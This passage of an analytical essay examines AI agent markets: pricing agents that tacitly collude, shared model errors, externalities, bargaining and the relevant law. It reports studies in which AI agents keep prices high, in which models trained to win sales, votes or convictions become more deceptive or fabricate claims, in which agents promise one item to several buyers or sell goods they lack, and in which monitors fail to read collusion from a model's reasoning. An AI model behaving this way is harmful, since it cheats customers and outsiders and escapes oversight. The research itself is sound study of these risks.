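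In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They used a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and started each game near the competitive price. The average price was $1.67 when they told the agents to maximise profit, and $1.90 when they also told them to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion. They conclude that tacit collusion persists even when people tell the agents not to collude.

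The profits suggest a narrower conclusion. In the table, 0 percent is the profit firms earn at the competitive price and 100 percent is the profit they earn at the monopoly price. The GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 results come from Fish and colleagues, and the rest from Riemer and colleagues.

| Model | Instructions | Average price | Share of the possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Maximise profit, with a reminder about undercutting | $1.69 | 55 percent |
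| GPT-5.2 | Maximise profit | $1.79 | 43 percent |
| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit | $1.67 | 44 percent |
| Small DeepSeek model | Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.90 | 19 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit | $1.55 | 20 percent |
| GPT-5.4 | Maximise profit and avoid collusion | $1.47 | 0 percent |

When told to avoid collusion, the DeepSeek agents charged more but earned less, which looks more like confusion than a successful cartel. Riemer and colleagues call this behavior less rational. GPT-5.4 followed the same instruction and charged the competitive price, so a capable model can apparently compete if asked.

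Investigators may find it hard to tell from a model's written reasoning whether it is competing or colluding. Riemer and colleagues also altered the DeepSeek model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to make it compete or collude. This moved the average price between $1.49 and $1.77, but none of the seven language models that read its written reasoning could track the change.

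### Would this happen in real markets?

Critics point out that real markets have uncertain demand, firms with different costs, and new competitors. Uncertain demand seems to matter least, since prices or profits stayed above the competitive level even when the two research teams varied demand at random. The number and variety of agents matter more. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient language-model agents raised prices by 22 percent, while two that cared only about the present barely raised them. A language model paired with a Q-learning program stayed near the competitive price for 1,000 rounds. Three language-model agents took longer to collude than two but could reach higher prices. With four, prices fell and collusion became less stable. Tacit collusion is therefore more likely between two petrol stations in a remote town than among hundreds of phone-case sellers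 on a website.

A mild preference for early profits may not prevent collusion. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profits were better than later ones, the average price stayed at $1.69 and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

High prices do not prove collusion either. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market where prices rose above the competitive level but the agents did not punish price cuts. The more likely explanation was that the market's structure gave some producers the power to charge more. Evidence from real firms has the same problem. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017, as evidence of collusion. Fish and colleagues cite another study in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, though those firms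 may differ from others in many ways. Neither study tested language models, but airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI to set prices.

### Loyalty can be the cause

An agent that avoids price wars may be perfectly loyal to its seller, since it earns the seller more money, as the seller asked. A more loyal or more capable agent would not solve the lack of price competition, and might make it worse by planning further ahead.

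In Parfit's examples, loyal agents harm their own principals because they are stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but here they escape it and customers pay higher prices. If the agents of Heath's two petrol stations learn that undercutting each other is unprofitable in the long run, the invisible-hand defense loses the competition it relies on.

A seller could tell its agent not to collude, but it has little reason to. In the GPT-5.4 games, each firm earned about 9 percent less when both agents had that instruction. Competition law also gives the seller little reason, because it mostly targets agreements and these agents made none. The seller may not know that its agent could collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude if it helped set prices, it said no.

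Buyers' agents can do the same to sellers. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for items that both valued equally. Competition should have pushed the bids up to about the full value. But when told that low bids bring higher profits, the agents often bid well below that value, and each made an average profit of 11.5 percent of an item's value per auction.

Tacit collusion is less of a threat to the adversarial-system defense. In a dispute over $2,500, one side gains only what the other loses, so the advocates cannot both get more money by going easy on each other. They could both save effort by searching less, but each would then risk losing to an opponent who searched harder.

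### When accurate shopping agents raise prices

Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents with lower search costs or better information about products can intensify competition. But Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) show in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* that accurate shopping software can also raise prices, even when no firms collude.

In their model, there are three products, of high, middle and low quality, and a platform lists two of them. Shoppers comparing two products pay too much attention to price or quality, whichever differs by the larger proportion. In equilibrium, this is price. The software can find all three products and knows how much each shopper values quality. An assistant recommends the best two and lets the shopper choose, while an agent picks the best one and asks only for approval.

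Suppose the platform lists the high- and middle-quality products, and an assistant makes the low-quality one easy to find too. Shoppers who care most about quality now compare the middle-quality product with the high-quality one, while thrifty shoppers compare it with the low-quality one, which is the cheapest. The middle-quality seller has to charge everyone the same price, so it can't cut its price for thrifty shoppers without giving the others a discount too. It may therefore give up on thrifty shoppers and charge more. The high-quality seller then faces less competition and raises its price too.

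Agents can also raise prices because they give quality its full weight. When shoppers focus too much on price, sellers have to keep prices low. When an agent does the choosing, a better product can sell for more.

An example with invented figures shows how the effect depends on what shoppers could find before. Three photo-editing programs cost nothing to copy. The middle one is 90 percent as good as the best, and the basic one is half as good. The keenest customer would pay $1,000 for the best program, and shoppers without AI give quality only 70 percent of its proper weight. The formulas in Guo and colleagues give these prices:

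| Programs the platform lists | Prices without AI | Prices of the same programs with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best and middle | $45 and $20 | $63 and $26 |
| Best and basic | $200 and $50 | $63 and $7 |

On the platform that listed the best and basic programs, agents introduce a close rival to the best one, and prices fall sharply. On the second platform, shoppers were already comparing two close rivals. There, the agents add only a much worse program and remove the bias that kept prices down, so both prices rise. Whenever both listed prices rise under agents in this model, consumers as a group are worse off. If shoppers had given quality its full weight from the start, the agents would have slightly lowered the second platform's prices, from $65 and $29.

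These theoretical results assume that the software has perfect information about what each shopper wants. The agents in Anthropic's book-trading experiment fell far short of that. But the model shows that accurate, loyal shopping agents are not enough to guarantee lower prices.

### Failing alike

Even agents that compete can undermine both defenses through correlated failure, in which many of them make the same mistake at once because they run on the same or similar models. Hadfield and Koh explain that mistakes by buyers' agents do not stop prices from reflecting what people want if each buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero, but that prices can mislead everyone if the mistakes are shared.

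Suppose 10,000 agents estimate what a new phone is worth to their principals, and each is typically off by $20. If their errors are independent and unbiased, the average estimate is typically off by only 20 cents. If a quarter of the variance in their errors comes from a shared source, the average is typically off by $10, as it would be with four independent agents, and adding more agents would hardly help. Hayek admired prices because they combine knowledge from many people, but thousands of copies of one model may contribute little more knowledge than a single copy would.

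Different models can share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

AI models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. A panel of AI arbitrators could therefore be less reliable than its best member.

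Shared errors are a serious problem for the adversarial-system defense, which needs someone to notice each mistake. Suppose a contract entitles a customer to a refund, but models misread the relevant clause 10 percent of the time. If the customer's agent and the arbitrator make independent errors, both misread it in 1 percent of cases. If they run on the same model and always err together, both misread it in 10 percent of cases, and the customer loses even though her agent was loyal and the arbitrator was neutral.

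Repetition can also be mistaken for confirmation. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Market Is the Reward* that agreement among copies of one agent should count as a single source. In their simulated market, traders bet on future events and a monitor reported evidence. Paying the monitor for every report, instead of only for new evidence, filled the record with repeats and raised wrongly settled bets from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation.

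### A better algorithm can make decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that the overall quality of decisions can fall when everyone uses the most accurate model. In the paper's setup, two firms each hire one person. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters or with a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use.

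Suppose one candidate is outstanding and the others are equally ordinary. Each firm's recruiters independently rank her first 80 percent of the time and last otherwise. The algorithm ranks her first 90 percent of the time and last otherwise, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring her.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
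| **Firm uses its own recruiters** | 48 percent | 44 percent |
| **Firm uses the algorithm** | 54 percent | 45 percent |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both firms use it, and each has a 45 percent chance of hiring her. Each would have had a 48 percent chance if both had relied on their own recruiters, because one firm's recruiters can choose her when the other's overlook her. When the shared algorithm makes a mistake, both firms miss her. This is another Prisoner's Dilemma. A loyal agent that picks the most accurate model for its principal can contribute to a worse result for everyone, including its principal. A sufficiently accurate algorithm avoids the problem. In this example, both firms would do better sharing an algorithm that ranked her first 97 percent of the time than relying on their own recruiters.

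Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that a shared hiring algorithm need not leave more people without jobs, because the firms still fill the same number of positions. They accept that relying on one algorithm can waste the information in a varied set of algorithms. Combining several into one could solve this in principle, but they doubt that it is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results are reassuring about hiring, where a second firm can hire a candidate the first overlooked. A customer in a dispute has no such second chance, so she loses if the arbitrator and her agent misread a clause in the same way.

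### One model on both sides

In the all-Opus markets of *Project Deal*, the same model represented both the buyer and the seller in every deal. This could become common if a few developers supply most agents. The American Bar Association's model rules strictly limit such arrangements for lawyers. A lawyer whose clients have conflicting interests must reasonably believe they can represent each client well, and generally needs informed written consent from each. Even with consent, a lawyer may not represent one client in a claim against another in the same lawsuit. These restrictions usually extend to other lawyers in the same firm.

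It is unclear how to apply this rule to AI agents. Two copies of a model need not share memory, so, like two lawyers who trained at the same school, they need not know each other's secrets. But their developer is more like a law firm, because it earns money from both clients, may store both conversations, and can use a single update to change how both agents bargain. If the law treated developers as law firms, the parties to many ordinary sales would have to consent to their agents sharing a developer, and in arbitration one developer could not supply both advocates at all.

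The lawyers' rule guards against divided loyalty and leaked secrets, but it was not designed for advocates who think alike. Two separate developers could satisfy it and still supply models that misread the same clause. Using the same model on both sides may do little harm in ordinary bargaining. Liang and Xu found that pairs of agents running the same model captured about the same share of the possible gains as pairs running different models.

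Copies of a model might also find it easier to cooperate. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if they play only once. In the used-car example, such agents could both bargain openly, and each principal would expect $1,000 instead of $500. But if two rival sellers used such agents, both could charge $1.93 from the first round without having to threaten a price war.

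## Who bears the costs outside the bargain?

Even when agents compete and choose well for their principals, their trades can harm people who take no part in them. The first welfare theorem does not cover such externalities.

In the market with four buyers and four sellers, the two best trades created gains of $7 and $3. Suppose each trade also costs an outsider $4, perhaps because the delivery vans keep her awake. The traders still gain $10, but she loses $8, so the net gain is $2. If only the first trade took place, the net gain would be $7 − $4 = $3. The buyer and seller in the second trade still want to make it, even though it does more harm than good.

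A charge of $4 per trade would stop the second pair from trading, because they would have to pay more than they gain. The first pair would still trade, because they would have $3 left. The agents could stay as loyal as before, since the charge turns the outsider's loss into a cost for their own principals. But someone has to know how large that loss is. A charge of $2 would let the second trade through, and a charge of $8 would stop both. Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, see this need for precise knowledge as a weakness of such charges and instead propose payments tied to publicly observable outcomes.

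More faithful agents would not stop the second trade, because a faithful agent accepts any deal that leaves its principal better off. More capable agents might do more harm. Suppose the two sellers' agents find a delivery firm that saves $1 per item but uses older vans, which do the outsider $3 more harm. The traders now gain $12 and she loses $14, so the market does more harm than good. An agent that followed Heath's rule against exploiting market failures would refuse the cheaper firm, but only if it knew about the vans.

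### Training agents to win

Sellers have a reason to train their agents to win more customers. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else such training changes. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained each model on its winning messages. In one version, they also trained it to predict the audience's thoughts. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

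The table shows the results for that version. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original model minus 50 percentage points. Another model, GPT-4o, judged which messages misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9 percent | 1.3 percent |
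| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3 percent | 2.6 percent |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7 percent | 7.2 percent |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1 percent | 6.4 percent |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7 percent | 4.8 percent |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8 percent | 5.5 percent |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. For example, one sales pitch came to describe a watch case as silicone, a material the product description did not mention. Both models also produced more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behavior in social media posts.

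The headline figures in the abstract sound more dramatic, but most of them combine results from different models. The abstract pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with 14.0 percent more deceptive marketing, but the Llama model with that gain in sales had a 5.7 percent rise in deception. It also pairs a 4.9 percent gain in votes with 22.3 percent more disinformation, and those figures come from two different models. Only the third pair, a 7.5 percent gain in engagement with 188.6 percent more disinformation, comes from a single trained model.

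Some of the increases are also small in absolute terms. The 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, and the original model's score varied by more than that between checks. The increase in Qwen's social media disinformation, about 32 more posts out of 1,024, is much more reliable. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation did not increase on average. They also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, and the trained Llama model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent.

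A later study found a much larger effect in a different setting. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models prosecute historical cases from London's Old Bailey before a juror played by a larger model. They rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for moving the juror towards conviction. When the juror started out doubtful, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. No defense lawyer took part, so the experiment does not show how many of these claims an opponent would have exposed.

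Wei and colleagues also tried to prevent the dishonesty. Penalties for misconduct cut the number of dishonest or coercive tactics by more than half, but prosecutors trained with penalties were less persuasive than those trained without them. Another group learned to recognise fabricated claims almost perfectly, yet used about as many dishonest or coercive tactics as before.

Training for profit has similar effects in bargaining. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small model to make money haggling over groceries. It got better prices and became less honest. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid. When they trained one model to play both sides, fewer deals went through, and the total gains fell by up to 14 percent of what was available. But in the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception*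 (2026), agents with explicit permission to deceive did so more often without winning more.

An agent's deception harms people outside the bargain as well as the customer who is party to it. An honest seller loses business to a rival whose agent makes up a claim about a silicone case, and a false post can mislead people who never follow the account that published it. El and Zou point out that the public usually bears such harms, while the company that runs the model pays only if a court finds it liable.

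### Selling what someone else has bought

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for misconduct in simulated marketplaces where agents buy and sell second-hand goods for ordinary people. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days, then put one of five models in charge of 20 agents in each market for another week. They ran that week once under each of three sets of instructions. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. The second set added targets and deadlines for completing deals. The third told agents to take other traders' money, for example by listing goods they did not own.

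The simulator recorded each item's owner and condition, so Wang and colleagues could check the agents' claims. They counted six kinds of failure, including overstating an item's condition, confirming a sale too early and sharing personal information.

Even under ordinary instructions, all five models sometimes promised one item to several buyers. They tried this 71 times without deadlines and 107 times with them. Much of the increase came from the agents making more deals under deadlines (1,921, up from 1,457), and attempts per 100 deals rose only from 4.9 to 5.6. Each double promise still harms someone outside the bargain. If a seller's agent promises the same tablet to two people, one of them will go without, and may have turned down another tablet in the meantime.

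The third set of instructions shows what a loyal agent may do for a dishonest principal. Under these instructions, the share of sellers' completed deals in which the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated rose from 15 to 33 percent. The share rose from 14 to 55 percent for GPT-5.4, but only from 13 to 16 percent for GPT-5.5. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from sales of goods the sellers never had.

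Wang and colleagues then recalculated these earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected an item would notice the problem and refuse to pay. Agents with ordinary instructions would have earned $17.65 a week and those told to cheat $18.18. Inspection would therefore have removed nearly all the profit from cheating, but buyers could inspect goods only when they met the seller in person, not when the goods were sent by post.

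### When the reader pays

In Tullock's contests, the two sides waste their own money on efforts that cancel out. If software does the writing, much of the burden shifts to whoever has to read what it produces.

Suppose a charity gives out 100 grants by lottery among applications that pass a five-minute check, with at most one grant per person. If 400 people apply once each, everyone has a 25 percent chance. If one person's agent submits ten applications instead, her chance rises to about 94 percent. If everyone's agent does the same, each person's chance returns to 25 percent, but the charity has to spend 333 hours checking applications instead of 33. A loyal agent still has good reason to send the extra nine, because the charity's staff, not its principal, spend the time checking them.

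The charity could limit each person to one application. Courts have less freedom to turn people away, and American federal courts are already receiving many more lawsuits from people without lawyers. Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases. The share in which people represented themselves had long averaged 11 percent but reached 16.8 percent in fiscal year 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 27,370 pro se filings in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, a 52 percent increase in two years. People had filed another 29,323 by May 2026.

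Each case also produces more paperwork. Shah and Levy found that docket entries (the court's record of filings and orders) from the first 180 days of such cases have risen by 158 percent per court since before AI tools became common. The cases are not ending any faster, so other people probably have to wait longer for a judge.

AI appears to be part of the reason. Shah and Levy tested 1,600 complaints for AI-generated text, and the share that tested positive rose from almost none before AI tools arrived to more than 18 percent in 2026. The increase in cases is concentrated in areas such as consumer credit and civil rights, where much of the drafting is formulaic. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in the local courts of two California counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially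 for People Without Lawyers*.

This does not prove that AI caused the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that debt and defaults have also risen. Filings by people without lawyers grew by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession and predated AI chatbots.

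More lawsuits are not necessarily a waste, since some of the people filing them may have had good claims that they could not afford to bring before. *The New Pro Se*, which analysed about 2.8 million filings, found that drafting with AI was not associated with better results in court. But if the same share of a larger number of cases succeeds, more people win. A new lawsuit can also bring a court evidence it would never have seen. Still, the extra cases burden the courts, and the people who file them do not bear most of that burden.

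### Interests without an agent

The outsider in the four-buyer example could hire an agent if someone gave her a place in the negotiations, but other outsiders can't. People who will be born in 2100 can't instruct an agent today, and neither can a hen whose eggs two agents are bargaining over. Some people alive now can't hire one because they have no bank account or reliable internet connection, or can't afford the subscription.

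The adversarial-system defense has trouble with such interests because it requires an advocate for each one. If someone has no advocate, the two sides may even agree at that person's expense. Suppose a buyer claims $2,500 from a dealer because a leak made her car's engine overheat, and the dealer has ten more cars with the same leak. If he keeps quiet about the leaks, he will get $3,000 more for those cars in total, but the next ten buyers will lose $25,000. So he offers the first buyer $4,000 to drop her complaint and tell no one. If both sides' agents are loyal, they accept the deal. The arbitrator never hears from the next ten buyers, who don't yet know they have anything to complain about.

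A government or charity could appoint agents for those who have none, as courts appoint guardians for children. This would be easier for people who only lack access to an agent, such as a person without a bank account, because they can still say what they want. Anthropic's book-trading agents misjudged their principals' tastes after a five-minute conversation, and an agent for hens or for people in 2100 could not have any conversation with them. It would act on its sponsor's beliefs about what they wanted, and they could never correct it.

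### Could the outsiders bargain too?

The best reply to all this is that outsiders are left out of the bargain only because bargaining used to be too difficult. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if the law makes clear who has which rights and there are no transaction costs, the people involved will agree on an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, applies this idea to AI agents in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma has an agent that sets a price for diesel trucks to use their street, and a truck's agent either pays or reroutes the truck.

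In the four-buyer market, if the traders have a right to disturb the outsider, her agent can offer the second pair $3.50 not to trade. They accept because trading would bring them only $3, and she avoids a $4 loss. If she instead has a right to peace and quiet, the first pair can pay her $5.50 for permission to trade, but the second pair cannot afford to pay her enough. The table compares everyone's outcomes with no trade at all.

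| | Traders have the right to disturb her | She has the right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Gain $7.00 | Gain $1.50 |
| Second pair | Gain $3.50 | No change |
| Outsider | Loses $7.50 | Gains $1.50 |
| **Total** | **Gain $3.00** | **Gain $3.00** |

In both cases only the first trade takes place, and no official has to estimate the harm. But the deal that stops the second trade creates just $1 of value, so it will not happen if negotiating it costs more. Lawyers charge far more than that, but an AI agent might do it for pennies. This is the strongest part of Krier's argument, and it is plausible for disputes between a few neighbours over noise or parking.

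Bargaining between two parties can fail even when it takes little time or effort. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) imagines one agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and another that walks away after two, so they never agree. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested agents that write their own contracts and found that they did poorly when the parties' situations differed. Another problem is hold-up, in which one party invests in a deal and the other then demands better terms. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested a type of contract that, in an earlier experiment, had encouraged people to invest. It did not protect investment between two AI agents.

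### Free riders and hold-outs

When a bargain needs many parties, the main difficulty becomes free-riding rather than the effort of negotiating. Suppose a factory has the right to emit smoke that does $5 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, but would install a filter for $30,000. The residents could cover this by contributing $3 each. But a loyal agent reasons that if the others raise enough money, its principal gets clean air without paying, and if they don't, another $3 won't help, so it refuses either way. If every agent does the same, the factory doesn't install the filter, and each resident suffers $5 of harm to avoid paying $3.

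*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes the same point about automation. In its model, each firm that replaces workers reduces demand for other firms' products. The paper argues that one proposed solution, giving every worker an agent that bargains with employers, would not change firms' incentives. Even if negotiation were free, each firm would still do best by automating.

Agents could use conditional contracts, which people find too laborious to arrange in large groups. For example, a contract might charge each resident $3 only if all 10,000 sign. Nobody could get clean air for free, but any resident could refuse to sign until the others paid his share and more. If the contract needed only 9,000 signatures, no single hold-out could block it, but each agent would again serve its principal best by keeping him among the 1,000 who pay nothing.

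Giving the residents a right to clean air removes the need to collect money from them, but the factory then needs every resident's permission. To deal with hold-outs, Krier proposes a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for all. He argues that exaggerating is pointless because it might prevent the deal and would not increase the member's own payment.

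But the member whose figure sets the price can gain by overstating it. Suppose three homeowners would accept $5,000, $6,000 and $10,000 from a developer who would pay up to $45,000 in total. To satisfy all three, the common payment must be $10,000 each. If the third owner claims to need $14,000, the total rises to $42,000, the developer still agrees, and she gets $4,000 more. A loyal agent that could guess the developer's limit would make this claim for her.

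In ordinary markets, the loss from private information shrinks as the number of traders grows. But for projects that a whole group must share, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that the chance of agreement can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when the project is almost certainly worth more than it costs. This can happen when each person's valuation is private and anyone may refuse to take part. Agents that bargain instantly would not avoid this result, because it does not depend on how long bargaining takes.

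Agreements among several parties may also be unstable. *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges* (2025) describes a well-known three-party example in which the party left out of any deal can always offer one of the others something better, so negotiations never end. Coase was not persuaded that such examples mattered in practice. They could matter more with AI agents, which can change partners thousands of times a day.

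Krier also suggests making owners who name a high price pay a regular tax on it, so that exaggerating becomes expensive, and making groups that block a project compensate everyone who would have benefited. Both remedies might work, but neither is voluntary. An owner who expects to profit as the last hold-out will not agree to the tax, so a government would have to impose it. Krier accepts that the state must enforce contracts and would leave some neighbourhood decisions to a vote, but these remedies would give the state a larger role than that.

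### Who starts with which rights?

The outsider in the table above is $9 better off if the law gives her a right to quiet than if it gives the traders a right to disturb her. Coase's theorem does not determine which rule is fair. Krier calls this a constitutional choice, and would start from existing law and change it through democratic politics. He also acknowledges that wealth affects the bargain. If the outsider has only $2 to spare, she cannot pay the second pair to stop, even though the vans keep her awake. Krier suggests giving poor people free agents, as courts provide public defenders. A free agent would help her negotiate, but she would still have only $2 to offer.

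Letting people sell their right to do harm also encourages threats. The buyer who values the item at $6 and the seller whose cost is $7 would together lose $1 by trading, so they normally wouldn't trade. But once the outsider has paid the second pair to stop, the agents for this buyer and seller can announce that they are about to trade too. The outsider doesn't know their limits, and preventing another delivery is worth almost $4 to her. A loyal agent has a reason to make this threat, and cheap agents could find many more people to threaten.

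The RealReal's reservations raise the same issue. If shoppers could pay each other to release items, someone who badly wanted a handbag could buy another shopper's reservation. But agents would then start reserving handbags their principals did not want, to sell the reservations. The shop could avoid this by charging for each reservation.

Krier concedes that bargaining cannot stop someone who intends to release a pathogen, and leaves such dangers to the state. Bargaining also cannot protect future people or animals, because they have nothing to offer and no way to accept or refuse a deal. A government could give an appointed agent the right to object on their behalf, but it would then have to decide how much their interests count, which is the kind of judgment Krier hoped to leave to the people affected.

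## Which rules would AI agent markets need, and which exist?

Most of the conditions on which the two defenses depend require someone to write and enforce a rule. For example, it takes a rule for anyone to be charged for noisy deliveries or appointed to speak for people born in 2100. The table matches seven kinds of rule to the conditions they could supply, and shows where each stood in the United States and the European Union in early December 2026.

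| Rule | Condition it could supply | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Agents choose what is best for their principals | The EU bans hidden paid placement in search results, but it is unclear whether this covers an agent that simply buys | Amazon does not say how its agent weighs its own products |
| Fiduciary duties | Agents stay loyal when nobody can check | A US senator has proposed them | Four leading chatbots' consumer terms promised none in April |
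| Liability | Whoever can prevent a harm pays for it | Neither the US nor the EU has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes | Consumer terms leave most of the risk with users |
| Identification of agents | Others know whom they are dealing with | EU developers must tell people, but not other software, that they are dealing with AI | Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself |
| Competition law | Rival agents really compete | Both ban price-fixing agreements, but largely leave tacit collusion alone | Investigators can rarely tell collusion from ordinary high prices |
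| Dispute resolution | A neutral judge makes a binding decision | Courts and arbitrators are available, without special rules for AI advocates | Marketplaces often judge complaints about their own sellers |
| Access to platforms | Buyers' agents can reach many sellers | A US court has limited shops' use of hacking law, and EU law is unclear | Amazon blocks Muse |

### Who answers for an agent?

Two AI agents can already make a binding contract in the United States. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, recognizes deals between programs even if no person reviewed them. Companies may also have to honor what their software promises. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites Air Canada, which had to compensate a passenger after its customer-service software promised a price the airline did not want to offer. The car dealer who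 withdrew his chatbot's offer might have lost a similar case.

It is less clear what an agent's developer owes the user. A human agent has a legal duty of loyalty to the principal, but an AI agent is software and cannot have one. Desai and Riedl therefore use the law of agency as a list of harms to prevent instead of applying it directly to software. They find that engineers already have good ways to limit what an agent can do, because it usually acts through channels that other companies' programs control. But computer science has no equivalent of the duties to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest, and they want developers to build these duties into training.

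Senator Mark Warner wants the law to require something similar. His bill would create a federal registry of trusted agents and make agents act like fiduciaries, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. A fiduciary must put the client's interests first. A legal duty would give users someone to sue, but a user who needs 780 purchases to detect a bias will rarely know she has a reason to sue. The registry could help more if it tested agents before listing them.

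Liability also affects how much developers spend to prevent honest mistakes. Suppose an agent orders the wrong item once in every 100 purchases and each mistake costs $50, so the average loss is 50 cents per purchase. The developer could halve the errors by spending 10 cents per purchase on extra checks. If users bear the losses and cannot compare agents' error rates, the developer has little reason to spend the money. If the developer bears the losses, spending 10 cents saves it 25 cents. Users should still pay for mistakes caused by their own careless instructions, or they will stop taking care.

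New European product liability rules apply to software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the money lost when an AI agent makes a bad purchase. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) points out that existing rules give little guidance on how to divide such losses between the consumer, the agent's provider and the seller.

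Busch traces many of the gaps to an assumption that the buyer is a human looking at a screen. For example, EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, and nobody has settled whether an agent can do this for them. The law also protects people from manipulative web design but gives their agents no equivalent protection from hidden instructions. However, agents could make disclosure rules work better. Those rules are designed to spare human attention, and an agent can read all the small print.

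On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices. It covers AI agents acting on people's behalf, as Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) notes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Commission could fine companies up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the rules are unlikely to apply before 2028.

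Even then, the Act would not cover some of the harms in the earlier examples. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) concerns what businesses do to consumers, so it would not apply to a private owner whose agent keeps quiet about a leaking cooling system. It would also restrict personalised prices only when the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is a child or otherwise vulnerable, which would not stop a shop from working out that an audiophile will pay $500 for headphones and charging him that much.

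Competition law has a similar gap. A California law that took effect in January 2026 forbids firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or from coercing others into adopting the algorithm's recommended prices. If two petrol stations' separate agents learn to avoid price wars, the stations have neither agreed to anything nor coerced anyone. Riemer and colleagues want agents to be certified before they are allowed to make market decisions. An examiner could test each agent in repeated pricing games, but GPT-5.4's results suggest that the agent's pricing would depend on the instructions the seller later gives it.

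### May a shop keep agents out?

The leading American case on access concerns Comet, Perplexity's web browser, which has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. In March 2026 Amazon won an order keeping the assistant out of its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw the order out on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on the meaning of "access", because hacking laws punish a person who accesses a computer without permission. The court held that the assistant is a tool, so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon.

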